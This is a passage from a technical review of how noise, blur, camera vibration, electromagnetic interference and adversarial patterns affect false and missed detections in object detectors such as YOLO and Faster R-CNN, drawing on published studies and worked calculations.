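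If the clean images produced 73 false positives, the count is lower at every noise level. If they produced 40, the count rises to 56 at the mildest noise level, returns to about 40 at 2%, and falls to 22 at 5%. Blurred images have fewer false positives than clean ones if the clean count is 73, but more if it is 40. The paper's conclusion that false positives decrease as noise increases therefore depends, for the step from clean images to the mildest noise, on the count of 73, which is probably wrong. If the correct count is 40, the increase to 56 is small enough that chance could explain part of it.

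Whichever count is right, most of the errors are missed firearms. At 5% noise, the detector misses 867 of 1,024 firearms and reports 22 false boxes, or one per 40 images. Because every image contains a firearm, some of those false boxes may be rifles labelled "handgun", second boxes on the same gun, or boxes that cover only the barrel, rather than hallucinated objects.

### Sea urchins in noisy water

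In underwater photographs, noise seems to leave the number of false boxes about the same. Nabahirwa, Song and colleagues (2025) trained five detectors, from YOLOv8 to YOLOv12, on photographs of sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish for *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models*. They tested the detectors on 1,000 other photographs and on altered copies of those photographs. The noisy copies had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale, plus 1% salt-and-pepper noise.

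For YOLOv12m, precision fell from 0.808 on the original photographs to 0.597 on the noisy ones, and recall fell from 0.690 to 0.241. The paper gives no count of false positives, but one can estimate it from these two numbers:

$$\frac{FP}{TP+FN} = R \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

The detector produced 0.164 false positives per labelled object on the original photographs and 0.163 on the noisy ones. For every 100 labelled animals, that means 69 correct boxes and 16 false ones on the originals, compared with 24 correct and 16 false on the noisy versions. Nearly all of the drop in precision therefore came from missed animals rather than invented ones.

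The estimate is rough because the reported precision and recall are averages over four classes with very different numbers of animals, and because the paper gives two different mAP values for YOLOv12m on noisy photographs, 0.192 in one table and 0.292 in another. The 16 false boxes also may not be the same ones as before, even though the total is unchanged.

### Five YOLO versions and a mild kind of noise

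*Evaluating the Impact of Gaussian Noise on YOLO-Based Object Detection*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reports much smaller effects. It uses one small dataset of 1,339 images showing people together with statues, mannequins, robots and other things that look like people. The researchers trained medium-sized versions of YOLOv8 to YOLOv12 on 70% of the images and kept 15%, about 200, for testing. They then added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 on the 0–255 scale.

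Recall fell as the noise increased, while precision stayed fairly flat, mostly between 88% and 92%. These are the changes the preprint spells out for two of the models:

| Model | Measure | Clean | Noise of 20 | Noise of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10m | Recall | 84.7% | not stated | 80.6% |
| YOLOv10m | mAP at overlap 0.5 | 87.7% | not stated | 84.8% |
| YOLOv8m | Precision | 90.6% or 85.6% | 91.3% | lower than at 20 |
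| YOLOv8m | mAP at overlap 0.5 | 89.9% | not stated | 86.8% |

The preprint gives two values for YOLOv8m's precision on clean images, and they differ by more than most of the effects it describes. If YOLOv10m's precision had stayed at exactly 90%, its false positives would have barely changed as recall dropped, falling from about 9.4 per 100 labelled objects on clean images to 9.0 at the highest noise level.

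The noise was also fairly mild. A standard deviation of 30 out of 255 corresponds to a PSNR of about 18.6 decibels, which falls between severities 1 and 3 of the Gaussian noise that Becker and colleagues measured on COCO. The preprint therefore provides little evidence about the upper half of the usual severity scale.

Ultralytics, the software behind these YOLO models, by default reports precision and recall at the confidence threshold that best balances them on the images under test. If the researchers kept that default, the threshold may have changed with each noise level, and the flat precision may partly reflect that adjustment. A car or camera with a fixed threshold would behave differently. The same could apply to the underwater results.

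A mannequin labelled "person" doesn't count as a hallucinated detection, so a dataset full of mannequins is poorly suited to finding cases where a detector reports a person on empty ground.

### What steady precision can hide

Suppose a set of images contains 100 labelled objects, and a detector produces these boxes before and after someone adds noise:

| | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes | 80 | 40 |
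| Wrong labels, duplicates and badly placed boxes | 16 | 4 |
| Hallucinated detections | 4 | 6 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Precision is unchanged and false positives have halved, from 20 to 10, but hallucinated detections have risen from four to six. At least two of the six are new, and all six may be if the original four disappeared.

The numbers are made up, but there is a reason to expect a similar pattern. A duplicate or a wrong label requires the detector to respond to a real object, so these errors tend to disappear when noise hides the object. A box on bare road doesn't depend on any object, so there is no such reason for it to disappear. False positives can therefore fall overall, as they did in the firearm study at 5% noise, while hallucinated detections increase. The fall doesn't show that hallucinated detections did increase, and only a paired test could show whether they did.

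A fall in mAP is weaker evidence still. In the firearm study, mAP at an overlap of 0.5 dropped from 0.900 on clean images to 0.520 at 5% noise, while false positives fell by about half, or by more than two thirds if the clean count really was 73. Anyone who took the drop in mAP as a sign of hallucination would have got the direction of the false-positive count wrong. (The 0.520 is odd in itself. The detector found only 15% of the firearms at the 0.5 threshold, and AP can't exceed recall on the same boxes, so the software presumably used lower-scoring boxes as well or smoothed the curve in a different way.)

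Average confidence can also fall without any false boxes, because noise often lowers the scores of real objects by hiding part of the evidence for them. In a sample image from the July 2026 preprint, most of the YOLO versions detected two people with scores of about 0.80 to 0.92 under light noise. Under heavy noise, several versions found only one person and scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.60, with no false boxes.

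The average confidence of the reported boxes can rise even when the detector gets worse. Corral-Sanz shows an image with two handguns that score 0.7 and 0.9 at 1% noise, an average of 0.80. At 2% noise the detector misses the gun that scored 0.7, and the other scores 0.81. The average rises slightly because the missed gun no longer counts toward it.

### Noise compared with blur

In the firearm study, noise mostly made the detector miss real guns. At the highest noise level, it had 867 misses and 22 false positives. The strongest blur led to fewer misses (232) but more false positives (58). The detector could usually still recognise a blurred gun, so it kept most of its boxes, including the wrong ones.

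In the underwater study, all five YOLO versions were also less accurate overall on noisy photographs than on blurred ones. YOLO11m's mAP fell from 0.752 on the originals to 0.498 with blur and 0.143 with noise. This score again does not separate misses from false positives.

But zoom blur, which imitates a lens zooming during the exposure, can be worse than any noise. In *WiSE-OD*, Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) tested a Faster R-CNN that they had trained on infrared images of pedestrians. Its average precision was 93.7 on clean images. At severity 5, it fell to between 64.8 and 71.3 for the three types of noise, 80.5 for defocus blur, 78.3 for motion blur and 11.2 for zoom blur. Zoom blur smears objects outwards from the centre of the image, so some of that loss may come from boxes that no longer fit their labels.

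None of these comparisons uses noise and blur of equal strength, and it's not obvious how to match them. Adding salt-and-pepper noise to 1% of the pixels gives a PSNR of roughly 23 to 26 decibels, depending on the brightness of the image. By that measure the noise is a little weaker than the standard defocus blur at severity 3, but it still raised the number of missed firearms from 176 to 448.

*AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that search for people in aerial photographs, gives an even clearer case. At the highest of three severities, simulated smoke and dust reduced image contrast to almost the same value (0.0475 and 0.0489), but YOLOv11 found 39% of the people through one and 6% through the other. These are recall figures, so they concern only missed people.

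Noise may be more likely than blur to create false boxes on some images, since it adds edges that the scene doesn't have, but the data from Corral-Sanz don't establish this. In a test that bears on the question, images were shrunk to half their width and height and then enlarged, either by repeating pixels, which leaves hard, blocky edges, or by methods that smooth them. On 100 images from a second firearm dataset, the blocky version raised false positives from 6 to 19 while correct boxes fell from 59 to 15. The smoothed versions had 4 or 5 false positives. On the main test set, however, the blocky images had fewer false positives than the smoothed ones, 43 against 53 to 58.

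### Is there a peak at moderate severity?

It seems plausible that false boxes are most common at moderate levels of corruption. Very mild corruption changes little, and very severe corruption can stop a detector from reporting any boxes. If the total number of boxes falls with severity while the share that are wrong rises, the number of false boxes can peak between these extremes.

The firearm data follow this pattern if the number of false positives on clean images is 40. As noise increases, the total number of boxes falls from 888 to 632, 443 and 179, while the share that are wrong rises from 4.5% to 8.9%, 9.5% and 12.3%. False positives therefore rise from 40 to 56 at 1% noise, then fall to 42 and 22. If the clean-image count is 73 instead, false positives don't peak at any of the tested noise levels.

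Even with the lower count, the peak comes at the mildest noise level in the study rather than at moderate severity, although that level already reduces the share of firearms found from 83% to 56%. Corral-Sanz tested nothing between 0 and 1%, so the real maximum could lie there. It would probably also move with the confidence threshold. At 0.25 instead of 0.5, more low-confidence boxes would survive at each noise level, and the count might keep rising up to a higher noise level.

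Other distortions in the same study don't show a peak in false positives. With blur, false positives stay almost level from kernel size 3 to 13. As the images get darker, false positives rise from 44 to 55 to 63, and the detector still finds more than half of the firearms at the darkest setting. Perhaps false positives only start to decline when a corruption is strong enough to remove most detections, which neither the blur nor the darkening was.

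False positives increased most in a test that added black squares to the images instead of noise or blur. The squares left much of each image sharp, and the detector kept reporting many boxes. When the squares covered 30% of each image, false positives rose to between 193 and 240, depending on the number of squares, while the detector still found at least 74% of the firearms. Many of the new boxes may fit only the visible part of a gun that a square partly hides.

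The July 2026 preprint provides little evidence on this question. YOLOv8m's precision was slightly higher at a noise level of 20 than at 30, so the share of its boxes that were false didn't peak at 20. But the changes were small, and the noise never became strong enough to suppress most detections. The underwater study used only one strength of noise for its main comparison.

### Smoke without clouds

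*Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-based Wildfire Prediction Models* (2024), a study of models that detect smoke in images from remote cameras, provides the best direct evidence that noise can make a detector report something that isn't there. It adds increasingly strong noise to the whole image and compares YOLOv8n, a small convolutional model, with RT-DETR-l, a transformer.

At the highest noise level, RT-DETR-l's mAP fell by 99% and YOLOv8n's by 90%. Real smoke often became harder to detect. In one example, RT-DETR-l's confidence in a plume dropped from 0.82 to 0.38.

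Precision also fell in both models. Under noise, both could report clouds as smoke, which is closer to a wrong label than to a hallucinated detection. But RT-DETR-l also reported smoke in noisy images without any clouds. Those detections were hallucinated unless the box contained something else that looked like smoke, such as a patch of mist.

The study gives examples showing that these errors can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they do. A fire service would want to know the number of false alarms per thousand smoke-free images, both clean and noisy. The closest published test for general-purpose detectors is COCO-FP, Liu and colleagues' set of images without COCO objects, which contains only clean photographs. Researchers could fairly easily add noise to those images and run the same detectors again.

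## Can camera vibration or a deliberate attack produce objects that are not there?

Both camera vibration and deliberate attacks can make a detector report objects that are not there. Detectors have reported a person on a bare road after sound shook the camera, and a bench on an empty pavement after sound disrupted the camera's stabiliser. An attacker who can tune the disturbance to a particular detector can cause such errors in most images. Untuned vibration has also caused them, but nobody has measured how often.

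### A webcam shaken by sound

The webcam footage with the zebras and the traffic light comes from an experiment that Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory published in June 2026. They mounted a webcam rigidly on a loudspeaker and pointed it at a monitor showing 100 COCO photographs, one at a time. The camera filmed each photograph for three seconds at a time, both in silence and while the speaker played different steady tones. YOLO11 then labelled every frame.

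The webcam has no image stabiliser. The researchers think the sound acted mainly on its autofocus, which contains a lightweight lens that can slide back and forth. Most tones had little effect, but tones in two low-frequency bands made the frames blurred, jittery and skewed. In those bands, the "detection rate" fell by nearly 10% and average confidence by more than 7%.

Neither figure counts hallucinated detections. The paper defines the detection rate as the share of reported boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5. Suppose YOLO11 reports 100 boxes in silence and 80 of them reach 0.5. Very different changes could then lower the rate by a tenth, from 80% to 72%:

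| What the vibration does | Boxes reported | Boxes at 0.5 or above | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Lowers the scores of eight real objects to below 0.5 | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| Hides 29 real objects that had scored above 0.5 | 71 | 51 | 72% |
| Adds 11 false boxes with low scores | 111 | 80 | 72% |
| Adds 20 false boxes with high scores | 120 | 100 | 83% |

In the last row, the detector reports 20 nonexistent objects with high confidence, and the detection rate goes up. The drop in average confidence is just as ambiguous.

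The remaining evidence is the example images. Of the two false "person" boxes, only the one on the road is a hallucinated detection, although the paper labels it a "misclassification". The paper therefore provides one clear example and no rate for any type of error.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of frames, because all the frames in a three-second video show the same photograph under the same tone and so are far from independent. The researchers used one camera model and fixed it to the speaker. They argue that low-frequency sound could affect cameras from further away and suggest that the errors start in the network's early layers, but they didn't test either idea.

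Their recordings would suit a paired test well, because the photographs don't move and the silent videos provide the clean copies.

### How a stabiliser can blur a still camera

Many phones, and some cameras in vehicles, have an image stabiliser. Small motion sensors measure how the camera accelerates and rotates, and the stabiliser shifts the lens or the image the opposite way. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used sound to make these sensors register movement that wasn't happening. The stabiliser corrected for the false movement and blurred the picture, even if the camera was still.

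Each pixel of the blurred image is an average over the exposure time $T$:

$$B(i,j) = \frac{1}{T}\int_{-T}^{0} X\big(i+u(t),\, j+v(t)\big)\,dt$$

$X$ is the sharp image, $B$ is the blurred one, and $u(t)$ and $v(t)$ are the shifts at time $t$. False sideways movement produces straight streaks, false forward movement produces streaks running out from the centre, and false rotation produces arcs. The averaging can erase a car's outline. It can also change the shapes and colours in a part of the image with no objects enough that the detector reports an object there.

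Vibration can even add edges. *Poltergeist* aims for a steady false movement, but a camera that vibrates back and forth slows down at both ends of each swing and spends much of its time there. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), a study of attacks on software that follows objects through video, describes the camera's position $x$ during a swing of size $\alpha$ with this distribution:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\alpha^2 - x^2}}, \qquad -\alpha < x < \alpha$$

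A vibrating camera spends about 29% of its time in the outermost 10% of its range, so a single edge can appear as two faint ones, whereas Gaussian blur only softens it. If the exposure is much shorter than one swing, the frame will contain an ordinary smear instead. The doubled edges come from a simulation, and nobody has yet shown that they cause more false boxes than ordinary blur does.

### How often tuned blur creates an object

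Ji and colleagues first simulated the blur on 200 images from each of two driving datasets. For each attack, a search program adjusted three accelerations and one rotation, guided only by the detector's output. They tested YOLO versions 3 to 5, Faster R-CNN and a detector from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. Later they tried the attack on a real phone in a moving car, using Faster R-CNN.

| Intended error | Simulation, any class | Simulation, one chosen class | Phone in a moving car, one chosen class |
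|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a real object | 100% | does not apply | 98.3% |
| Create an object | 69.5% to 97.9% | 16.6% to 46.2% | 43.7% |
| Change an object's label | 67.0% to 99.6% | 16.6% to 34.1% | 43.1% |

The ranges cover the detectors and datasets. Hiding an object was easier than creating a chosen one, which fits the finding that noise mostly makes detectors miss objects. Success in creating an object also depended heavily on its class. In the simulations, the search could create a car in 57.5% to 90.5% of images but a stop sign in only 0.5% to 16.5%.

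The paper's summary also gives 87.9% for creating an object from any of six classes that matter on roads. This is the average for four detectors, not all five as stated there, because the researchers did not run that version of the attack separately on Apollo.

The 43.7% success rate from the moving car is less reliable than the simulated results. It is the average of four five-second videos, one per scene, with success rates of 17.1%, 37.9%, 43.9% and 75.7%. Each video has 150 frames, but successive frames are so alike that the result is closer to four independent observations than to 600.

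Some created objects may not be hallucinations. The search favours new boxes that barely overlap the boxes on the clean image, but it can't exclude real objects the detector had missed there, and there were many of these. On the same 200 images from one dataset, YOLOv3 found 741 objects of the six classes and YOLOv5 found 1,708. If blur raised the detector's confidence in a missed car just over the threshold, the car could be counted as a created object.

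A blur doesn't have to be optimised to create a confident false box. Before running the search, Ji and colleagues applied randomly chosen blurs in an image editor. In one published example, YOLOv3 reported nothing in a patch of the sharp image. After three different blurs, it reported a person there with a score of 0.90, a boat with 0.89 and a car with 0.85. These are selected examples, and the paper doesn't say how many blurs the researchers tried.

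The search's high success rates don't measure how often random blur creates false boxes either. If 2% of random blurs created a false box in a given image, a search that tried 200 independent blurs would still find at least one that did about 98% of the time, because $1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$.

Everyday sound is unlikely to trigger this fault. When the researchers played white noise, speech and ordinary tones at the phone, its motion sensors hardly reacted. They did not test cameras built into self-driving cars, and they say it is unclear which products are at risk.

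### Radio interference and coloured strips

Radio interference can also disturb a camera, and some studies of it counted both kinds of error. The cable between an image sensor and its processor acts as a weak antenna. Strong interference corrupts some of the image data, the camera discards the damaged rows, and later rows move up to fill the gap. Alternate rows of the sensor record different colours, so the software misreads the colours and a strip appears across the image.

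Jiang, Ji and colleagues worked out this mechanism in *GlitchHiker* (2023). Their success rates against object detectors ranged from 81% to 99.3%, according to *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2024), but those figures count both invented objects and hidden real ones.

In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) took 94 pairs of photographs of a road from a bridge. They took the two photographs in each pair in quick succession, one with electromagnetic interference and one without. They added 85 pairs from the GlitchHiker data, which show traffic photographs on a monitor. They then removed by hand the errors that the interference had not caused, which makes this the closest published match to a paired test.

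They tested Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and the transformer detector Co-DETR on both sets of pairs, each with and without extra training on undisturbed images of the scenes. Across these 12 combinations, the interference caused 769 missed objects and 221 false positives. Misses outnumbered false positives in 11 of them. The exception was Faster R-CNN without the extra training on the monitor images, which had 63 false positives (45 of them cars) and 23 misses.

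YOLOv8 produced the clearest hallucinations after the extra training, reporting 34 false trucks in the 94 disturbed photographs of the road. A heat map of the image regions that contributed to one of these detections suggested that the network had mistaken the coloured strips for parts of a truck. Other false positives in the study may be real objects with the wrong label, since a car reported as a truck can count as both a missed car and a false truck.

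The researchers tuned the interference to get into the cable and did not try to make the strips look like trucks or steer the detector in any other way. Their result is therefore more relevant to accidental faults than an optimised attack would be. A loose connector or a failing cable might produce similar strips, although nobody seems to have measured that.

A different kind of interference covers the image in faint red, green and blue bands. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors on 93 street scenes, again filmed from a monitor. The table shows rough estimates of the errors per 100 labelled objects, without and with the bands, calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures in the same way as for the sea urchins.

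| Detector | False positives | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 24 → 30 | 28 → 49 |
| YOLOv8n | 27 → 13 | 25 → 45 |
| YOLOv10n | 26 → 30 | 23 → 39 |
| YOLO11n | 20 → 26 | 29 → 45 |
| Faster R-CNN | 74 → 76 | 26 → 27 |
| DETR | 168 → 177 | 26 → 30 |

False positives and missed objects both rose for five of the six detectors, whereas false positives stayed level with the sea urchins. The increases are small, however, and include wrong labels and badly placed boxes. YOLOv8n's false positives fell by half. The high values for Faster R-CNN and DETR probably reflect a low confidence threshold.

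Interference can also put a picture of an object into the image. Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe earlier attacks that can add a pattern such as a white car to images from CCD sensors, an older type still common in scientific and industrial cameras. If a detector reports this car, the detection is hallucinated, because the scene contains no car. But the network has responded correctly to the pixels it received, so training it to cope with noise would not help.

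*Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (September 2026) reports that no effective defences exist against this kind of interference.

### Patterns designed to create boxes

An attacker who can edit the pixels directly can do far more than one who can only shake or disturb the camera. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) computed a single pattern that could be added to any image from a driving camera. The pattern was meant to slow detectors down by overloading non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes.

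The program that built the pattern used the detector's gradients, which show how each score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It adjusted the pattern step by step to raise the score of every candidate still below the confidence threshold. It also kept the false boxes small, so they overlapped less and the detector discarded fewer as duplicates.

On clean images, about 80 candidates per image passed YOLOv5's threshold of 0.25. With the strongest pattern, about 19,200 passed, roughly three quarters of the 25,200 that the supplement to *Phantom Sponges* gives for an image of 640 by 640 pixels. These counts are from before duplicate removal, so the user would see fewer boxes. With the strongest pattern, the detector kept only 18% of the boxes it had reported on the clean images. A milder pattern let about 9,000 candidates through and preserved 77%.

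A pattern aimed at the class "car" looks like thousands of tiny cars up close. When the researchers let the program choose the class, most of the false boxes were labeled as people or chairs, two of the most common classes in COCO.

Shapira and colleagues also tried random coloured pixels within the same size limit. These didn't flood the detector with candidates. The clean-up step even became slightly faster, which suggests that fewer candidates reached it.

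The optimised pattern was almost as harmless in this respect on detectors it wasn't made for. The strongest YOLOv5 pattern left about 10 candidates per image on YOLOv3 and 5 on YOLOv4, and these detectors kept only 10% and 5% of their original boxes. On those networks, the pattern acted much like heavy noise and hid real objects. But a pattern optimised on all three networks together produced between 11,800 and 14,500 candidates on each.

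Other attacks use objects in the scene. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) used an image generator to make natural-looking logos that traffic-sign detectors report as signs. The logos also fooled detectors other than the one used to make them, and they worked in physical tests. But a logo is a real object with an outline, so reporting it as a "danger sign" is a labelling error rather than a hallucinated detection.

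### Why random noise rarely does the same

For a small change to the image, the change in one candidate's score is roughly a weighted sum over the pixel values that affect it:

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value $i$, and $w_i$ measures how strongly the score depends on that value. With random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, about half of the terms raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The remaining change in the score is typically about $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert = \sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$.

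An optimised pattern makes every term positive and puts the largest changes where the weights are largest. It raises the score by $\sigma\sqrt{n}\,\lVert w\rVert$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times the change from typical noise of the same overall size. If a candidate depends on a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, $n$ is 12,288 and the change is about 110 times as large.

A deliberate attack can turn thousands of candidates into false detections at once because candidates in different parts of the image depend largely on different pixels. Random noise would have to produce each false detection separately by chance.

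Kevin Fu, one of the researchers behind *Poltergeist*, says in Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine* that an adversary can make a one-in-a-billion failure happen every time. Such rare failures can also happen without an attacker, because a camera that runs all day creates billions of chances for error. With 8,400 candidates per frame and 864,000 frames a day, a detector produces about 7.3 billion candidate scores daily. If noise had to raise each score by five standard deviations to reach the threshold, about 2,000 would cross it every day. If it had to raise them by seven, one would cross about every three and a half months. These figures assume independent, bell-shaped changes, which real networks don't have, but they show how strongly the number of false detections depends on how far below the threshold background candidates normally score.

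The weighted sum is also a poor guide to the scores when noise is strong. Many network layers set negative responses to zero, so the noise's positive and negative effects no longer cancel, and it can push many scores in the same direction. This could lower the scores of real objects and raise those of some patches of background.

*Phantom Sponges* therefore shows that small pixel changes can make a detector draw boxes around background. Its random control suggests that ordinary noise seldom produces many such boxes, but it can't rule out a few. If noise removed 20 of the 80 candidates and added three false ones, the total would still fall, and one of those three might be a nonexistent person on an empty road.

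## Do the errors start in the early convolutional layers?

Noise and blur disturb the early layers, but that disturbance alone can't explain a false detection. Sensor noise affects the early edge filters across the whole image, while a detector reports nonexistent objects in only a few places, if any. Later layers also remove part of the disturbance. Experiments that trace corruption through a network have mostly used classifiers or scored detectors by mAP, so they don't show which layer a false detection starts in.

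Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues proposed the early-layer explanation for the errors in their shaken webcam footage. In their account, vibration distorts edges and fine texture, affects the early convolutional layers most, and causes errors that persist through the rest of the network. They suspect that patterns left by the motion resemble object features and so produce boxes in blank areas. They did not record the output of any layer.

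Every pixel enters the network through the first layer, so any error that the pixels cause must pass through it. The hypothesis that errors start in the early layers is therefore testable only if it also means that a disturbance in certain early filters determines whether a false box appears, and that later layers pass the disturbance on largely unchanged. Alternatively, the early layers' outputs may change almost everywhere, and later layers may remove most of the change, with false boxes appearing where they fail to.

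### Noise in an edge filter

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the pixels under the grid by the weights and adds up the results. A classic example is the Sobel filter for vertical edges:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On a flat grey patch, the positive and negative weights cancel and the output is 0. At a sharp vertical edge where the brightness rises by $h$, the output is $4h$.

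A network learns its weights during training, but many first-layer filters end up with similar functions. *DeepCorrect* (Borkar and Karam, 2017) describes two kinds among the 96 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Some respond to edges in a particular direction and mostly ignore colour, while others are blob-shaped and respond to particular colours.

Now suppose that every pixel also receives independent noise with standard deviation $s$. As with a candidate's score, much of the noise cancels in the weighted sum. The variances of the independent terms add up, which leaves noise in the output with standard deviation

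$$\sigma_{\text{out}} = s\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If each pixel has independent noise with standard deviation $s$, the noise in a filter's output has a standard deviation of $s$ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The squared weights of the Sobel edge filter sum to 12, which gives $3.46s$. A filter that averages nine pixels has nine weights of 1/9, which gives $s/3$. The same sensor noise is therefore about ten times as large in the output of the edge filter.

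With $s = 10$ on the 0–255 scale, the Sobel output on a flat patch has a standard deviation of 34.6. A real edge of 25 grey levels gives an output of 100. On a flat, noisy image of 640 by 640 pixels, about 800 of the 409,600 positions would exceed 100 by chance.

Some of these false edge responses form short vertical fragments, typically a few pixels long, even when the noise in each pixel is independent. This happens because the filter uses some of the same pixels to compute neighbouring responses. For the Sobel filter, the noise in the responses at two vertically adjacent positions has a correlation of 0.67. A car's outline is much longer than these fragments, so later layers would still have to combine many of them to produce something resembling an outline.

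Next, the network applies a non-linear function to the filter's output. The simplest is the rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to 0. If the input is bell-shaped noise around 0, the average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,z)] = \frac{\sigma_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40\,\sigma_{\text{out}}$$

For the flat patch, noise raises the average response from exactly 0 to about 13.8.

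This shift mostly affects empty areas. At an edge with an output of 200, noise of 34.6 almost never pushes the value below 0, so the ReLU cuts off almost nothing and the average stays at 200. On bare road or clear sky, the ReLU cuts off half of the values, and a box there would count as a hallucinated detection.

Noise also raises the responses of filters for every edge direction, whereas a real vertical edge mainly activates filters for vertical edges. The responses to a noisy patch of road that reach the next layer should therefore resemble those to gravel or foliage more than those to the side of a car.

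Many YOLO versions replace ReLU with SiLU, a smoother function that multiplies each value $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so small negative values are reduced but not removed. Noise still raises the average output, but by much less than with ReLU when the noise is weak. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 at this point in the network, the average output is 0.21 with SiLU and 0.40 with ReLU. For a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages are 0.0025 and 0.04. In a YOLO model that uses SiLU, this shift may therefore be very small for weak noise and much larger for stronger noise.

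### Blur weakens edges

Blur weakens and widens the first layer's response to an edge, rather than adding random energy as noise does. If blur spreads a sharp edge evenly over 8 pixels, the brightness changes by $h/8$ per pixel. The Sobel filter compares columns two pixels apart, so its output is $4 \times 2h/8 = h$, a quarter of its output for the sharp edge. The response also extends over about eight positions instead of two.

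A uniform blur can't make a linear filter respond more strongly than its strongest response in the sharp image. Blurring and filtering are both weighted sums, and their order doesn't matter:

$$w * (k * x) = k * (w * x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $k$ is the blur and $*$ means sliding one grid of weights over the other. The right-hand side is an average of the filter's responses to the sharp image, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. (This ignores the borders of the image.)

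Blur can still make a filter respond where it did not before. For example, motion blur turns a headlight into a streak with two long edges. Sideways motion weakens vertical edges and leaves horizontal ones intact, so the remaining edges run in the same direction. If blur makes a detector report an object that is not there, the likely causes are moved edges and missing detail rather than extra edge energy.

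Borkar and Karam's measurements are partly consistent with this. They ranked AlexNet's filters by how much classification accuracy returned when they replaced a filter's corrupted output with its clean output. For blur, the most susceptible half of the first-layer filters were mainly edge filters. For noise, that half was a mix of edge filters and colour blobs, even though colour blob filters average pixels and so should pass on little noise. The ranking also depends on how much the later layers use each filter, so an important colour filter can rank high even if noise disturbs it only slightly.

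### From one layer to the next

After the ReLU, the values in the noisy flat patch have a mean of 13.8 and a standard deviation of about 20. If the next layer averages 16 independent values of this kind, the standard deviation falls to about 5, but the mean stays at 13.8. (Neighbouring values are partly correlated, so the real standard deviation would fall more slowly.) The random noise has become a fairly steady signal that further averaging can't remove. A later filter whose weights sum to 0 can remove it, because adding the same constant to all its inputs doesn't change its output.

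Normalisation can keep the shift going. Many convolutional networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ stored during training:

$$\hat z = \frac{z - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a feature averaged 20 in training, with a standard deviation of 10, and noise raises the average to 30. Before the layer applies its learned scale and offset, the normalised feature averages 1 instead of 0. If its values follow a bell curve, the share that passes a ReLU rises from 50% to 84%. The next layer then receives far more active inputs across the whole image than it did in training.

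Another possible problem is aliasing. Detectors shrink the feature grid in steps, from 640 by 640 pixels down to 20 by 20 cells. When a step keeps every second value without enough smoothing first, fine patterns turn into coarse ones. For example, stripes that repeat every 2.2 pixels turn into bands that repeat every 11 values on the smaller grid. That equals 22 original pixels, which may be about the width of a distant pedestrian.

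How much random noise survives also depends on the smoothing. Over the five halvings from 640 to 20, averaging two-by-two blocks would reduce the noise to 1/32 of its original strength, while keeping every second value would not reduce it at all. Real layers should be somewhere in between, because their learned filters smooth the image to some extent.

These calculations show how a disturbance could survive, but they don't predict how many false boxes it would cause. They also assume that the shift in the average matters, and there is some evidence against that. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied three language models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers rescaled the internal image features of corrupted photographs so that each feature had the same mean and spread as for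 clean photographs.

The test used 765 questions and the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5. Corruption lowered accuracy by 8.1, 12.3 and 10.4 percentage points in the three models. The better version of the correction, which adjusted its strength at each layer, recovered only 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 of those points. Most of the gain was on images with contrast changes, fog, defocus blur or zoom blur, and there was almost none on images with noise.

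The same kind of correction worked well for a simple classifier that used one average feature vector per image, probably because averaging removes disturbances that vary across the image and leaves the common shift, which the correction can remove. A detector scores features at each location separately, so it is probably more like the question-answering models.

These results don't rule out a normalisation problem in YOLO. The three models process images with vision transformers, which usually calculate their normalisation values from the current input, so stored training values can't cause the same mismatch. The accuracy scores also measure answers to questions and don't separate invented objects from missed ones.

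### Does the disturbance grow or fade?

In a test with random noise, the disturbance faded quickly. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, used VGG-19, a convolutional classifier trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer, at 10% of the input's total size, and measured the relative error in each later layer:

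$$E_l = \frac{\lVert \hat x_l - x_l \rVert}{\lVert x_l \rVert}$$

Here $x_l$ is the normal output of layer $l$ and $\hat x_l$ is its output with noise. The error fell rapidly from layer to layer, wherever the noise was added.

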